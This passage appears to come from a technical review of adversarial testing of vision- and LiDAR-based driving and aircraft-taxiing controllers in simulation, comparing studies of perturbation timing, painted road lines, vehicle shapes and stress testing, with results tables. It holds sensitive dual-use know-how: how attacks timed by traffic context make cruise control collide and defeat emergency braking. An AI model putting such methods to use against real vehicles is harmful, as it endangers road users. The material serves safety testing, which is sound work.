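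The researchers tested the generator in four environments. In the first, a drone approaches a car and normally stops about 15 metres away, and the attacker tries to drive it off. In the second, the attacker pushes a drone sideways at a busier junction. In the third, a car follows another car, using a Kalman filter to smooth the detections, and the attacker tries to cause a collision. In the fourth, a car with a multi-object tracker follows another in traffic, and the attacker tries to make it collide or fall more than 50 metres behind.

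The table gives the attacker's average final score and, in brackets, the share of drives that ended in a collision. Each attack figure covers 50 drives, the last ten from each of five separate training runs.

| Environment | No attack | Per-frame optimisation | Trained generator, no state estimator | With state estimator | With estimator and switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drone and car | 15.7 (0%) | 15.7 (0%) | 30.1 (74%) | 29.7 (76%) | 27.8 (52%) |
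| 2. Drone at busy junction | 1.8 (0%) | −0.4 (0%) | 5.4 (18%) | 9.4 (36%) | 2.6 (20%) |
| 3. Car following a car | 0 (0%) | 3.0 (30%) | 7.0 (66%) | 7.4 (74%) | 7.6 (76%) |
| 4. Car following in traffic | 3.7 (6%) | 3.2 (4%) | 10.4 (30%) | 9.9 (2%) | 9.3 (10%) |

Adding the state estimator to the generators had a small and inconsistent benefit. It raised the score clearly in the second environment, slightly in the third, and not at all in the other two. In the second environment, the perturbations were almost the same size with and without the estimator, so stronger perturbations don't explain the gain. But the scores varied widely between drives, and each generator was trained only five times, so the gain could be due to chance.

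Even this comparison measures only the value of the estimator, which adds information from earlier images, such as speed. It doesn't measure the value of following the vehicle, because the generator without the estimator still receives every new image, which shows where the target is. A fixed sequence of perturbations, recorded in one drive and replayed from a different start, would have been a better control.

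One check shows that the policy controls the direction of the error. In the second environment, the researchers retrained the attacker with the reward reversed, so that it gained by pushing the drone right instead of left. The drone then ended up on the other side. Merely blinding the detector would not have this effect.

The per-frame baseline is less informative because it differs from the trained generators in several ways. In the first three environments, it could change pixel values by up to 80 percent of the full range, compared with 5 percent for the trained generators. It took about a second per perturbation, so each one arrived late, and the researchers placed its false boxes by hand. In the fourth environment, it had the same 5 percent limit and hardly changed the images. With a limit above 20 percent, it did as well as the trained generators.

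The switch reduced the share of perturbed images from 100 percent to between 43 and 73 percent. The attacker's score hardly changed in the car-following environments, but most of the attack's effect disappeared in the second environment. An alternative switch based on Neural Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, perturbed fewer images and scored lower in three of the four environments.

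The switch probably did not preserve the scores by choosing good moments. If it worked as intended, it would perturb more often when the image network's loss was low. In the two drone environments it did so only weakly, with correlations of −0.06 and −0.11 between loss and attack rate. In the two car environments the correlations were 0.26 and 0.24, so it perturbed more often when the loss was high. Yet using fewer perturbations weakened the attack least in the car environments. Perhaps perturbing half or three quarters of the images was enough, whatever the timing. A switch that turned on at random at the same rate would have tested this.

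### Timing an attack by the danger of the situation

Zhou and colleagues time their attack according to the traffic situation. They tested the adaptive cruise control in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. A neural network estimates the distance and relative speed of the car ahead from the camera image, and a planner adjusts the speed to keep a safe gap. The attack makes the car ahead appear further away, so the tested car speeds up.

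Speeding up is dangerous only in some situations. Zhou and colleagues identify them with a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists combinations of situation and control action and marks those that could lead to an accident. For a car at speed $v$, a distance $d$ behind a car at speed $v_{\text{lead}}$, accelerating is hazardous if

$$\frac{d}{v} \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad v > v_{\text{lead}} .$$

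The ratio $d/v$ is the headway, the time the car needs to cover the gap at its current speed. The limit $\tau$ is about two to three seconds, or a gap of 54 to 80 metres at 60 miles per hour. The attack starts when both conditions hold. The rule needs no training data and applies to any cruise control that does the same job.

The generator perturbs only the part of the image that contains the car ahead, and only the pixels there that most influence the estimated distance. It is designed to increase the estimate gradually because a sudden jump would be easy to detect. As the car ahead moves and grows in the image, the generator shifts and enlarges the perturbation. It keeps the perturbation values it has already found, sets those for newly covered pixels to zero, and continues optimising from there. Building on earlier frames, as SPARK also does, helps fit the optimisation into the 50 milliseconds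 between images.

In four CARLA scenarios, the tested car starts at 60 miles per hour, 75 metres behind a slower car that holds its speed, brakes or accelerates. Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each attack, without a driver or emergency braking.

| Timing | Perturbation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| By safety context | Random pixel values | 0.7% |
| By safety context | Up to five gradient steps on each frame | 53.4% |
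| Random start and duration | Carried over between frames | 3.5% |
| By safety context | Carried over between frames | 100% |

The last two rows use the same method to generate the perturbation, so the difference between 3.5 and 100 percent is due to timing. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that information about the situation makes an attack more harmful. The paper's headline figure, a success rate 142.9 times higher, comes from the comparison with random pixel values and reflects the stronger perturbation rather than the timing.

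However, the baseline randomised both the start and the duration. Its attacks lasted between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, which may be too short to cause a collision whenever they start. Suppose the car is travelling at the same speed as the car ahead, and the attack makes it accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the limit in the study's safety checks. After 2.5 seconds it has gained about 6 metres on the car ahead. If it then brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, it gains less than 4 metres more before the speeds match again. An attack this short would rarely close a gap of tens of metres.

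*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) has baselines that separate the effect of an attack's start time from that of its duration. One randomises both, another randomises the start and fixes the duration at 2.5 seconds, and a third chooses the start by context and randomises the duration. The study altered the control commands directly, so its results don't show how much each factor matters for image perturbations.

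The comparison also doesn't show whether the perturbation itself has to respond to what the car does. The closest Zhou and colleagues came to testing a fixed sequence was replacing the live images with a seven-second recording of an earlier approach. When they started playback at a point that nearly matched the live view, 95.1 percent of runs ended in a collision. The recording didn't respond to the car, so an attacker who can replace the entire image hardly needs a perturbation that does. The patch, though, changed no pixel value by more than 1.5 percent of the full range. Testing a constant patch with the same limit and timing would have shown what updating the patch contributes.

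Other researchers let the adversary learn when to attack. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attack driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that the moments when an attack can do serious harm are rare and depend on the situation. Limiting how often the adversary may attack makes its training unstable because the adversary tries too few options, so they first train an expert policy to imitate successful attacks and then use it to guide the adversary. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes an adversary with a limited attack budget that helps train a more robust driving policy. The limit also helps training because constant perturbations would dominate what the driving policy learns.

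### What drivers and emergency braking prevented

Driver-assistance systems rely on a human driver, and many cars also have automatic emergency braking. Zhou and colleagues simulated both. Their simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after a warning, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a very short following distance or a visible disturbance in the displayed camera image. The simulations enforced OpenPilot's limits on acceleration and braking. The emergency brake either had its own camera, used the same perturbed images as the cruise control, or was off.

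| Attack, timed by safety context | No interventions | Driver, with emergency brake off or using perturbed images | Driver, with emergency brake on its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel values | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to five gradient steps on each frame | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Carried over between frames | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

The interventions prevented every collision under the two weaker attacks. Under the strongest attack, the driver and the limits prevented 174 of 1,000 collisions, and adding an emergency brake with its own camera raised that to 513. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the randomly timed attack with interventions, so the value of timing is unknown when a driver and an emergency brake are present.

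The 82.6 percent collision rate depends on what the simulated driver can notice. By default, the driver reacts to the image only if the average change exceeds 15 percent. This attack cannot trigger that reaction, because it changes no pixel value by more than 1.5 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, collisions fell to 20.4 percent of runs, and with 0.5 percent they fell to zero. In a separate study, 30 people watched videos of the patch at the strength used in these tests, and none said they would take over. That supports a high threshold for noticing changes to the image, but the study didn't test how quickly drivers notice that the car is getting too close.

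An emergency brake that uses the perturbed images receives the same false distance as the cruise control. To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues recorded the control commands that the attack had caused and replayed them with unaltered images, so that the emergency brake had correct information. Collisions fell from 82.6 to 34.5 percent. Much of the attack's success when the two systems share a camera therefore comes from disabling the emergency brake.

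The 48.7 percent with a separate camera is surprisingly high. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack changes the car's motion gradually, which delays the emergency brake. But by their published formula, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour should brake at 90 percent force once a collision is less than 9.6 seconds away. If it were closing at 5 metres per second, it would start braking 48 metres from the car ahead, which should be enough. They checked the brake only at speeds up to 58 kilometres per hour (36 miles per hour), so some of these collisions may be due to the simulated brake rather than the attack.

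### Feedback over a whole route

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) influence a car's path over a whole route. In their CARLA simulations, another vehicle drives ahead of the tested car and displays patterns on its own rear. A program called JackZebra uses a camera on the lead vehicle to estimate the tested car's state (its position and heading), compares it with the tester's chosen route, and selects one of a small set of fixed, prepared patterns to correct the difference.

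Sun and colleagues tested the attack on two end-to-end driving agents, each with 39 pairs of an original and an alternative route. For each agent, the attack succeeded on 34 pairs, meaning that the car reached the end of the alternative route. Across both agents, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to the simulated surroundings, such as narrow roads and the timing of traffic lights, and some to crashes of the simulator software.

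The car didn't steer in the intended direction after about a quarter of the pattern changes, yet most routes still succeeded. This is consistent with the feedback correcting earlier errors. But none of the simulated drives had the feedback switched off, so the patterns might have worked nearly as well in a preset order. Sun and colleagues used a preset order in tests on a small physical car, which mostly steered in the intended direction. However, those tests had no runs with feedback for comparison, and the researchers had programmed the car to drive straight ahead rather than follow a route. The tested car may also tend to follow a vehicle directly ahead. On the simulated routes, runs with a blank display and runs with a preset sequence of patterns would show how much the lead vehicle, the patterns and the feedback each contribute.

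## Changes to the scene optimised over whole simulated drives

A tester can paint lines on the simulated road or replace a nearby car with an unusually shaped one, rather than perturb camera frames. These changes stay fixed during each drive, so the tester gets feedback only between drives, using the score from one to choose the changes for the next.

Unlike a fixed pattern of pixel values, a fixed object still fits the car's view after the car has drifted, because the renderer draws it from the car's current position. In the lane-keeping example, the planned patterns failed because they were applied to images taken from positions they weren't planned for. Painted lines can't fail in that way, although their effect on the driving software may still depend on the viewpoint.

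### The objective and its missing gradient

The tester describes the object by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as a line's position and angle, and looks for the values that maximise a cost summed over the rollout:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t.$$

With the gradient of $J$, a tester would know after each drive how to adjust every parameter at once. Calculating it requires knowing how each image $z_t = G_\theta(x_t)$ changes with $\theta$:

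$$\frac{dz_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial G_\theta(x_t)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial G_\theta(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the change in how the object looks from a fixed viewpoint. The second is the change in the view caused by the object's earlier effect on the car's position, so this term contains the effect of the loop.

Driving simulators usually supply neither term. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by connecting a photorealistic simulator to a differentiable renderer, which can compute derivatives as well as images. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) describes an earlier combination, in which CARLA draws the background and a differentiable renderer draws the car on top. Even with a differentiable renderer, the gradient of $J$ also depends on the derivatives of the driving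 software and the vehicle dynamics at every step.

A tester could estimate the gradient by changing one parameter at a time and repeating the drive. With 35 parameters, one gradient step would take 36 drives, and 1,000 steps at 80 seconds per drive would take more than a month.

The number of collisions is also hard to optimise directly. A small change to a painted line usually leaves it the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the line. Testers therefore tend to maximise a smoother quantity, such as the change in steering, and count the collisions afterwards.

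### Searching for road markings

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in CARLA. They mainly tested a network that had learned to imitate human driving from camera images, the car's speed and a route instruction. Some of them had already tried such lines in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), which found right turns more vulnerable than straight driving.

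A single line of fixed length and width has two parameters, its position and its angle. A pair of parallel lines adds the gap between them, and a pair at independent angles has four parameters. With so few parameters, a tester can try a regular grid of values, but the grid grows quickly with each added parameter. At the same resolution, Boloor and colleagues needed about 375 drives for one line, 1,440 for parallel lines and 12,960 for independent lines. They put the last search at around 45 days on one graphics card. That looks too high, because at their reported 20 to 40 seconds per drive, it would take three to six days.

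They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate and have no available gradient. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores of the patterns tried so far. For any untried pattern, the model gives a predicted score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near patterns already tried and larger further away. If $J_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far, the expected improvement from trying a new pattern is

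$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, J - J_{\text{best}})\big] = (\mu - J_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(r) + \sigma\,\phi(r), \qquad r = \frac{\mu - J_{\text{best}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.08. A pattern with a predicted score of only 7 but a standard deviation of 4 has an expected improvement of 0.52, so the search would try it first. Finding the pattern with the highest expected improvement takes little time because it uses only the statistical model. The search then runs one drive with that pattern, adds the score to its data and updates the model.

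Each search used 1,000 drives, 400 with random patterns and 600 with patterns chosen by the model. A drive takes 20 to 40 seconds, so a search takes 6 to 11 hours on one simulator. In left turns, right turns and straight driving, Bayesian optimisation found more successful patterns than random search or a coarse grid with the same number of drives.

### The wrong score can hide a successful attack

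Boloor and colleagues compared three objectives. The first was the sum of the steering angles, maximised or minimised to push the car to one side. The second was the distance between the car's positions with and without the lines, compared frame by frame. The third was the sum of the absolute differences in steering between those two drives. The table gives the share of the 600 model-chosen drives in which the car committed an infraction, which was entering the opposite lane, leaving the road or hitting something.

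| Objective | Left turn, infraction | Straight, infraction | Right turn, infraction | Right turn, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% |
| Distance between positions | 35.4% | 76.2% | 42.8% | 24.0% |
| Sum of absolute steering differences | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

The sum of steering angles failed on the straight road because the car swerved when it reached the lines and then steered back, so the two movements cancelled. The network had learned to recover because its training included drives from randomly shifted starting positions. The sum of absolute differences counts both the swerve and the correction.

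In the PreScan experiments, the average absolute steering error on recorded images predicted lane departures poorly. The same measure works better here because it is calculated while the car drives in simulation. Once the car is off course, it steers differently from the undisturbed car, so the measure also includes the consequences of the first error.

The distance objective did badly in left turns, perhaps because it compares positions at the same moment. A car that drives faster without leaving its path would therefore score highly too. In one successful left-turn attack, the car also sped up and got further along its normal path.

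The percentages describe patterns that the search chose because similar ones had already scored well, so they don't measure the chance that a random line causes a crash. In the right turn, almost all of the 600 patterns caused a collision, which may mean that the search found one effective arrangement and tried many variations of it. In a separate grid search of parallel lines in right turns, successful patterns had angles in a narrow range, between 90 and 115 degrees.

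To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the pixels that caused them. In one right turn, the network normally followed the yellow centre line and steered right, with an output of +0.58. With the black lines on the road, it responded mainly to them and steered left, with an output of −0.18. The responses resembled those in an ordinary left turn, where the kerb dominated the view and the output was −0.24. The researchers suggest that the network treated the lines as a kerb, but they examined only this case.

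They also searched for lines that made the car take a different route through a junction without committing an infraction. They optimised the lines to match the steering recorded when the car had been instructed to take that route. They found such lines for five of the six combinations of intended and actual direction, with success rates between 1.4 and 25.9 percent, but found none that turned a car left when it should have gone straight on.

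### Painting the road onto recorded images

Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced most of the simulated drives with image editing. They recorded drives on the unaltered road, then added coloured rectangles to the images using a method that let them compute gradients.

A road surface is nearly flat, so a simple geometric transformation called a homography relates each point in the camera image to a point on a top-down plan of the road. To find it, the researchers placed coloured dots at known positions on the road and located them in each image. They also painted the whole test area in various colours to measure how paint of a given colour looks to the camera. For one rectangle, the edited image is

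$$z(\theta) = (1 - V_\theta)\,\tilde z + V_\theta\,(C c + b).$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the recorded image, $c$ is the colour of the paint, and $C$ and $b$ convert $c$ to the paint's colour in the image. The mask $V_\theta$ is 1 at pixels inside the rectangle, 0 at pixels outside it, and between 0 and 1 along its edges.

The formula gives the gradient with respect to the colour directly. For the shape, the program draws the rectangle at two nearby values of each parameter, such as its width, and approximates the derivative from the difference between the images. The rest of the gradient comes from the driving network, so the method needs white-box access to that network, unlike Bayesian optimisation.

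This provides the first term of the image derivative, the change in the object's appearance from a fixed viewpoint. It omits the second term, because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the rectangles look like. To compensate, Yang and colleagues recorded four trajectories, one with the network driving normally and three with its commands disturbed so that the car followed slightly different paths. They then looked for rectangles that changed the steering on all four. Such rectangles should still affect the steering after the car starts to deviate and its view changes.

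The four recordings and their calibration took 74 simulator runs per scenario. The search used 1,000 gradient steps of 8 seconds each. In total, this took about four hours, while Bayesian optimisation took more than 22 hours for 1,000 simulated drives on the same type of graphics card.

### Results in 40 driving scenarios

Yang and colleagues tested the patterns in CARLA on 40 stretches of road where the network normally drove without infractions. The car had to go straight on 16 of them, turn left on 12 and turn right on 12. They measured deviation as the average distance from points on one path to the nearest point on the other, so a change of speed alone does not count. They also drove each route ten times among randomly placed cars and pedestrians and added up penalty points, such as 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

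| Pattern | Deviation, Bayesian optimisation | Deviation, one recording | Deviation, four recordings | Penalty, Bayesian optimisation | Penalty, four recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 3.84 | 3.97 |
| One coloured rectangle | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 4.30 | 5.21 |
| Two | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 4.50 | 6.40 |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 4.53 | 6.03 |
| Four | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 3.69 | 6.40 |
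| Five | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 4.70 | 7.43 |

With four recordings, the patterns caused more deviation and higher penalties than those from Bayesian optimisation in every comparison. The difference was small for one black rectangle, which has four parameters, and large for five coloured rectangles, which together have 35.

Bayesian optimisation did almost no better with additional rectangles. A perfect search would do at least as well with five rectangles as with one, because it could hide the other four underneath the first. The lack of improvement therefore suggests that 1,000 drives were too few to search 35 parameters, and it is weak evidence of how much harm the best pattern could do.

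The choice of objective also put Bayesian optimisation at a disadvantage in the comparison. Yang and colleagues used the absolute value of the summed steering differences for both methods. In a live drive, swerves and corrections cancel in that sum, as they did in the first objective of Boloor and colleagues. They don't cancel on recorded images, because the method compares the network's outputs with and without the rectangles from the same viewpoint. The gap was widest on straight roads, as one would expect from this difference. With five rectangles, the average penalty on straight roads was 1.66 for Bayesian optimisation and 6.20 for the method using four recordings, while on right turns it was 7.83 and 9.46. Rerunning Bayesian optimisation with the sum of absolute differences would show how much of the gap remains.

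Yang and colleagues had optimised the patterns for a clear day at noon, but the patterns kept some of their effect in other weather and light. In cloud, rain and evening sun, the penalty for five rectangles fell from 7.43 to between 5.50 and 5.65, which was still higher than Bayesian optimisation achieved in any weather.

### What the deviated recordings contribute

A later version of the paper has a better test of whether recording several paths helps. There, Yang and colleagues used three recordings as standard: one of normal driving, one with disturbances to the left and one with disturbances to the right. This reduced the simulator runs to 61 per scenario and the total time to at most two and a half hours. They searched separately for patterns that push the car left and patterns that push it right, and kept the stronger result. Each search used the normal recording and the one disturbed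 in the same direction.

The table averages the published figures over the six kinds of pattern.

| Search | Average deviation | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| One recording | 1.06 | 4.1 |
| Three recordings, random disturbances | 1.05 | 5.0 |
| Three recordings, left and right, searched together | 1.15 | 5.1 |
| Three recordings, left and right, searched separately | 1.12 | 5.6 |
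| Seven recordings, left and right, searched separately | 1.18 | 5.7 |

Using three recordings instead of one raised the average penalty by about a third, but adding four more made hardly any difference. The recordings didn't have to come from the exact path the car would take under attack. Even random disturbances raised the penalty by a fifth.

The average deviation barely changed, though in the first version four recordings had increased it by 28 percent. One explanation is that the extra recordings turn near misses into infractions. A pattern that works only from the normal path may cause a swerve that the car corrects in time, while one that also works from a displaced path may push the car further over. Part of the gain from separate searches could come from making two attempts and keeping the better one, but the single joint search doesn't have that advantage.

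These results show that an attack can work in the loop without being designed in the loop. The patterns come from recorded images, without any feedback from an attacked drive, but they defeat the car's self-correction better than patterns from a search that had such feedback. The recordings do contain some information about the loop, because they include views that the car has only after it leaves its normal path.

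### Vehicle shapes in LiDAR simulation

*ADV3D* reaches the opposite conclusion, but it tests systems that use LiDAR and alters a vehicle, usually the nearest one ahead. Five parameters describe the vehicle. Three set its general form, within the range found in a collection of ordinary cars, vans and pickup trucks, and two scale its width and length by factors of 0.8 to 1.3.

*ADV3D* uses Bayesian optimisation with 100 drives per scenario, of which the first 11 only initialise the model. The search chooses the shape with the highest sum of predicted score and standard deviation, instead of the highest expected improvement. It avoids gradients so that it also works on systems and simulators that can't provide them.

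The scenarios are 100 recorded highway drives, each simulated for five seconds. Both systems have the same planner, but the first detects vehicles as boxes, while the second predicts which areas are occupied and how those areas will move. For each system, the paper compares the original vehicle shapes with open-loop shapes, found along the recorded path, and closed-loop shapes, found while the system drove. The system drove in all the final tests.

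| First system | Original | Open-loop shape | Closed-loop shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection precision | 88.2% | 88.3% | 80.1% |
| Detection recall | 89.4% | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| Average prediction error | 4.90 | 4.87 | 5.09 |
| Planned sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.203 | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| Planned jerk (m/s³) | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.427 |
| Executed sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
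| Executed jerk (m/s³) | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.401 |

| Second system | Original | Open-loop shape | Closed-loop shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy precision | 83.1% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Precision of predicted motion | 94.6% | 96.3% | 90.1% |
| Planned sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| Planned jerk (m/s³) | 0.319 | 0.451 | 0.456 |
| Executed sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.263 | 0.279 | 0.308 |
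| Executed jerk (m/s³) | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.431 |

For the first system, the open-loop shapes had almost no effect on detection. They produced 18 percent of the increase in executed sideways acceleration that the closed-loop shapes caused, and 9 percent of the increase in jerk. For the second system, the figures were 36 percent for sideways acceleration and 94 percent for jerk.

The second system's jerk rose by a third under the open-loop shapes even though its occupancy precision improved. Driving can evidently get rougher without any loss in the usual perception scores. Perception also got worse without making the driving much rougher when *ADV3D* ran a search that targeted detection alone in ten of the scenarios. The search reduced the first system's precision from 88.7 to 69.6 percent, but jerk increased only from 0.294 to 0.310, and sideways acceleration fell slightly.

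The closed-loop shapes have a built-in advantage in this comparison because the search picks the worst of 100 shapes in one drive, and the final test scores it in that same drive. Some of the extra harm may depend on the exact positions of the vehicles and disappear if the drive starts slightly differently. Running the final test from several starting positions would show how much of it does. The paper gives no measure of how widely the results varied between scenarios.

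Even the largest effects concern comfort. An increase of 0.071 m/s² in average sideways acceleration is less than one percent of gravity, although an average can hide a few abrupt manoeuvres. *ADV3D* neither optimised for collisions nor measured them, partly because they are too rare to guide the search and partly because the other vehicles followed their recorded behaviour. In one scenario where the other vehicles could react, closed-loop shapes doubled the jerk from 0.168 to 0.335, while open-loop shapes reduced it to 0.140.

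### Recorded deviations as a substitute for feedback

The findings of *ADV3D* and of Yang and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of recording. The open-loop search in *ADV3D* used only the original path, which is comparable to the single recording that also gave Yang and colleagues weaker results. Nobody has tried *ADV3D*'s open-loop search on several deviated paths, although the LiDAR simulator could produce them by moving the tested vehicle sideways or changing its speed. If that closed most of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop search, the benefit of closed-loop search would come from covering more viewpoints rather than from the vehicle's reactions to each candidate shape.

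The substitute may work less well for vehicles than for road markings. Paint on a flat road changes only the pixels it covers, and the tested network turned each image directly into steering. A differently shaped vehicle can also hide other vehicles behind it, and its effect on the driving depends on a planner that chooses among many possible paths. On a highway, braking changes the gap to the vehicle ahead for the rest of the drive, so a few recorded paths might not cover the situations that follow.

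The methods also differ in how many drives they need.

| Method | Simulator runs per scenario | Reported or calculated time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation of road lines, Boloor and colleagues | 1,000 | 6 to 11 hours |
| Four recordings, Yang and colleagues | 74 | about 4 hours |
| Three recordings, later version | 61 | up to 2.5 hours |
| Bayesian optimisation of vehicle shapes, *ADV3D* | 100 | 19.6 GPU hours |

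The time for *ADV3D* comes from a single scenario, so 100 similar scenarios would take nearly 2,000 GPU hours for each driving system. In that scenario, random search reduced detection precision almost as much as Bayesian optimisation did, to 52.4 percent compared with 50.3, but used five times as many drives. Only Bayesian optimisation increased the jerk.

Recordings save more drives when a tester wants to try many kinds of pattern. The recorded images and their calibration don't depend on the rectangles, so a tester can use the same 74 runs for all six pattern types, whereas Bayesian optimisation needs 6,000 drives to cover them. A tester could also use recordings to find a promising pattern and then refine it over a few dozen live drives, but none of these studies tried that.

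## Stress testing and reachability analysis of camera-based controllers

If Bayesian optimisation or another search over simulated drives finds no failure, that proves little, because a better search might find one. Testers can learn more by looking for the most likely failures, or by calculating which starting states are safe without simulating a drive from each one. Researchers have developed both approaches on a much simpler problem than driving, taxiing an aircraft along a runway using a camera.

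### The taxiing problem

In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport. Its state consists of its distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and its heading error $\theta$, the angle between its heading and the runway. A network estimates both from images from a camera on the right wing, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 10 metres from the centreline.

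Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed their network to be easy to analyse. They shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey values, so the network has 128 inputs, compared with 153,600 in the driving network described earlier. Their network has only 32 nonlinear units and no memory of earlier images. In 400 ordinary simulated runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

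### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing treats the choice of disturbances as a sequential decision problem, much like the adversary's problem in reinforcement learning. At each step the search picks a disturbance $\delta_t$, the simulator advances, and the search receives a reward:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the aircraft has left the taxiway,} \\ \log \rho(\delta_t) & \text{if the run continues,} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

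Here $\rho(\delta_t)$ is the assumed likelihood of the disturbance, and $d$ measures how far from a failure the run ended. The large penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make the search prioritize finding a failure, then finding a more likely one. Summing the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure has the highest total reward.

Searching over 128 pixel values at every step would take far too many simulations, so Julian and colleagues use Marabou, a neural network verification tool, to find the pixel perturbations. Given an amount, Marabou either returns a perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$ that changes the rudder command by at least that amount or proves that none exists. They test ten amounts in parallel and narrow the range until they know the largest possible change for that image to within 0.003. A gradient attack can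 find a large change but doesn't guarantee that it is close to the largest. The search then chooses only one number per step, which sets how far and in which direction to push the rudder command.

They tried two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences from one starting state and explores the promising branches more often. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each disturbance, so its result applies to any starting state. The table gives some of the tree-search results, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

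| Choices per step | Largest change per pixel value | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of 255 brightness levels. With a limit of 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step takes it off the taxiway. This fails at 0.035, where the search found that the aircraft must first turn right and then sharply left. With six choices per step, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it had enough momentum to leave the taxiway. A generator that maximises the error on the current frame would miss these failures, as in the earlier example of a car with sideways momentum. Choosing the best of 5,000 random perturbations at each step, with the limit at 0.035, never moved the aircraft more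 than 5 metres from the centreline.

In the failures, the perturbations had their largest effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues ran the same policy from other points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge.

The likelihoods used to identify the "most likely" failure can rank failures, but they don't estimate how often one would happen. The published log-likelihoods fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the failure at 0.028 requires a disturbance of 2.8 standard deviations on 26 images in a row. The likelihood also depends only on the largest pixel change, so a carefully computed worst-case pattern counts as no less likely than harmless noise of the same size.

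The search also does not guarantee finding the most likely failure. The six choices at 0.035 include the two in the simpler search, so the larger search could have found the 21-step failure, but it returned a much less likely one. If tree search can miss a known failure, finding none at 0.027 is weak evidence of safety. Marabou's proofs apply to single images, and the method does not extend them to the whole sequence.

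### Stress testing a commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a commercial trucking system. The method disturbs the perceived position of the nearest vehicle instead of the image, so each disturbance is only two numbers per step and no network verification is needed. The assumed noise grows with distance, with a standard deviation along the road of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues treat this as the largest error a sensor specification would permit, not as a model of a real sensor.

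In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. With randomly drawn noise, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1 percent of runs, but the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the stress test caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs.

The 94.6 percent figure measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not how common they are. None of the 2,000 random runs failed, so with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is below about 0.15 percent for this scenario and noise model. A stress test can't provide such a bound, but it can show what the remaining failures look like when random runs find none.

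The stress test also kept finding variations of one failure. Warner and colleagues compared it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate samples from noise, which they repeatedly retrained on the least safe 30 percent of the noise sequences it generated. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved more likely noise. Four of the nine were unavoidable by the end because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Finding a collision cost about 2 cents in computing with the stress test and 52 cents with the diffusion model.

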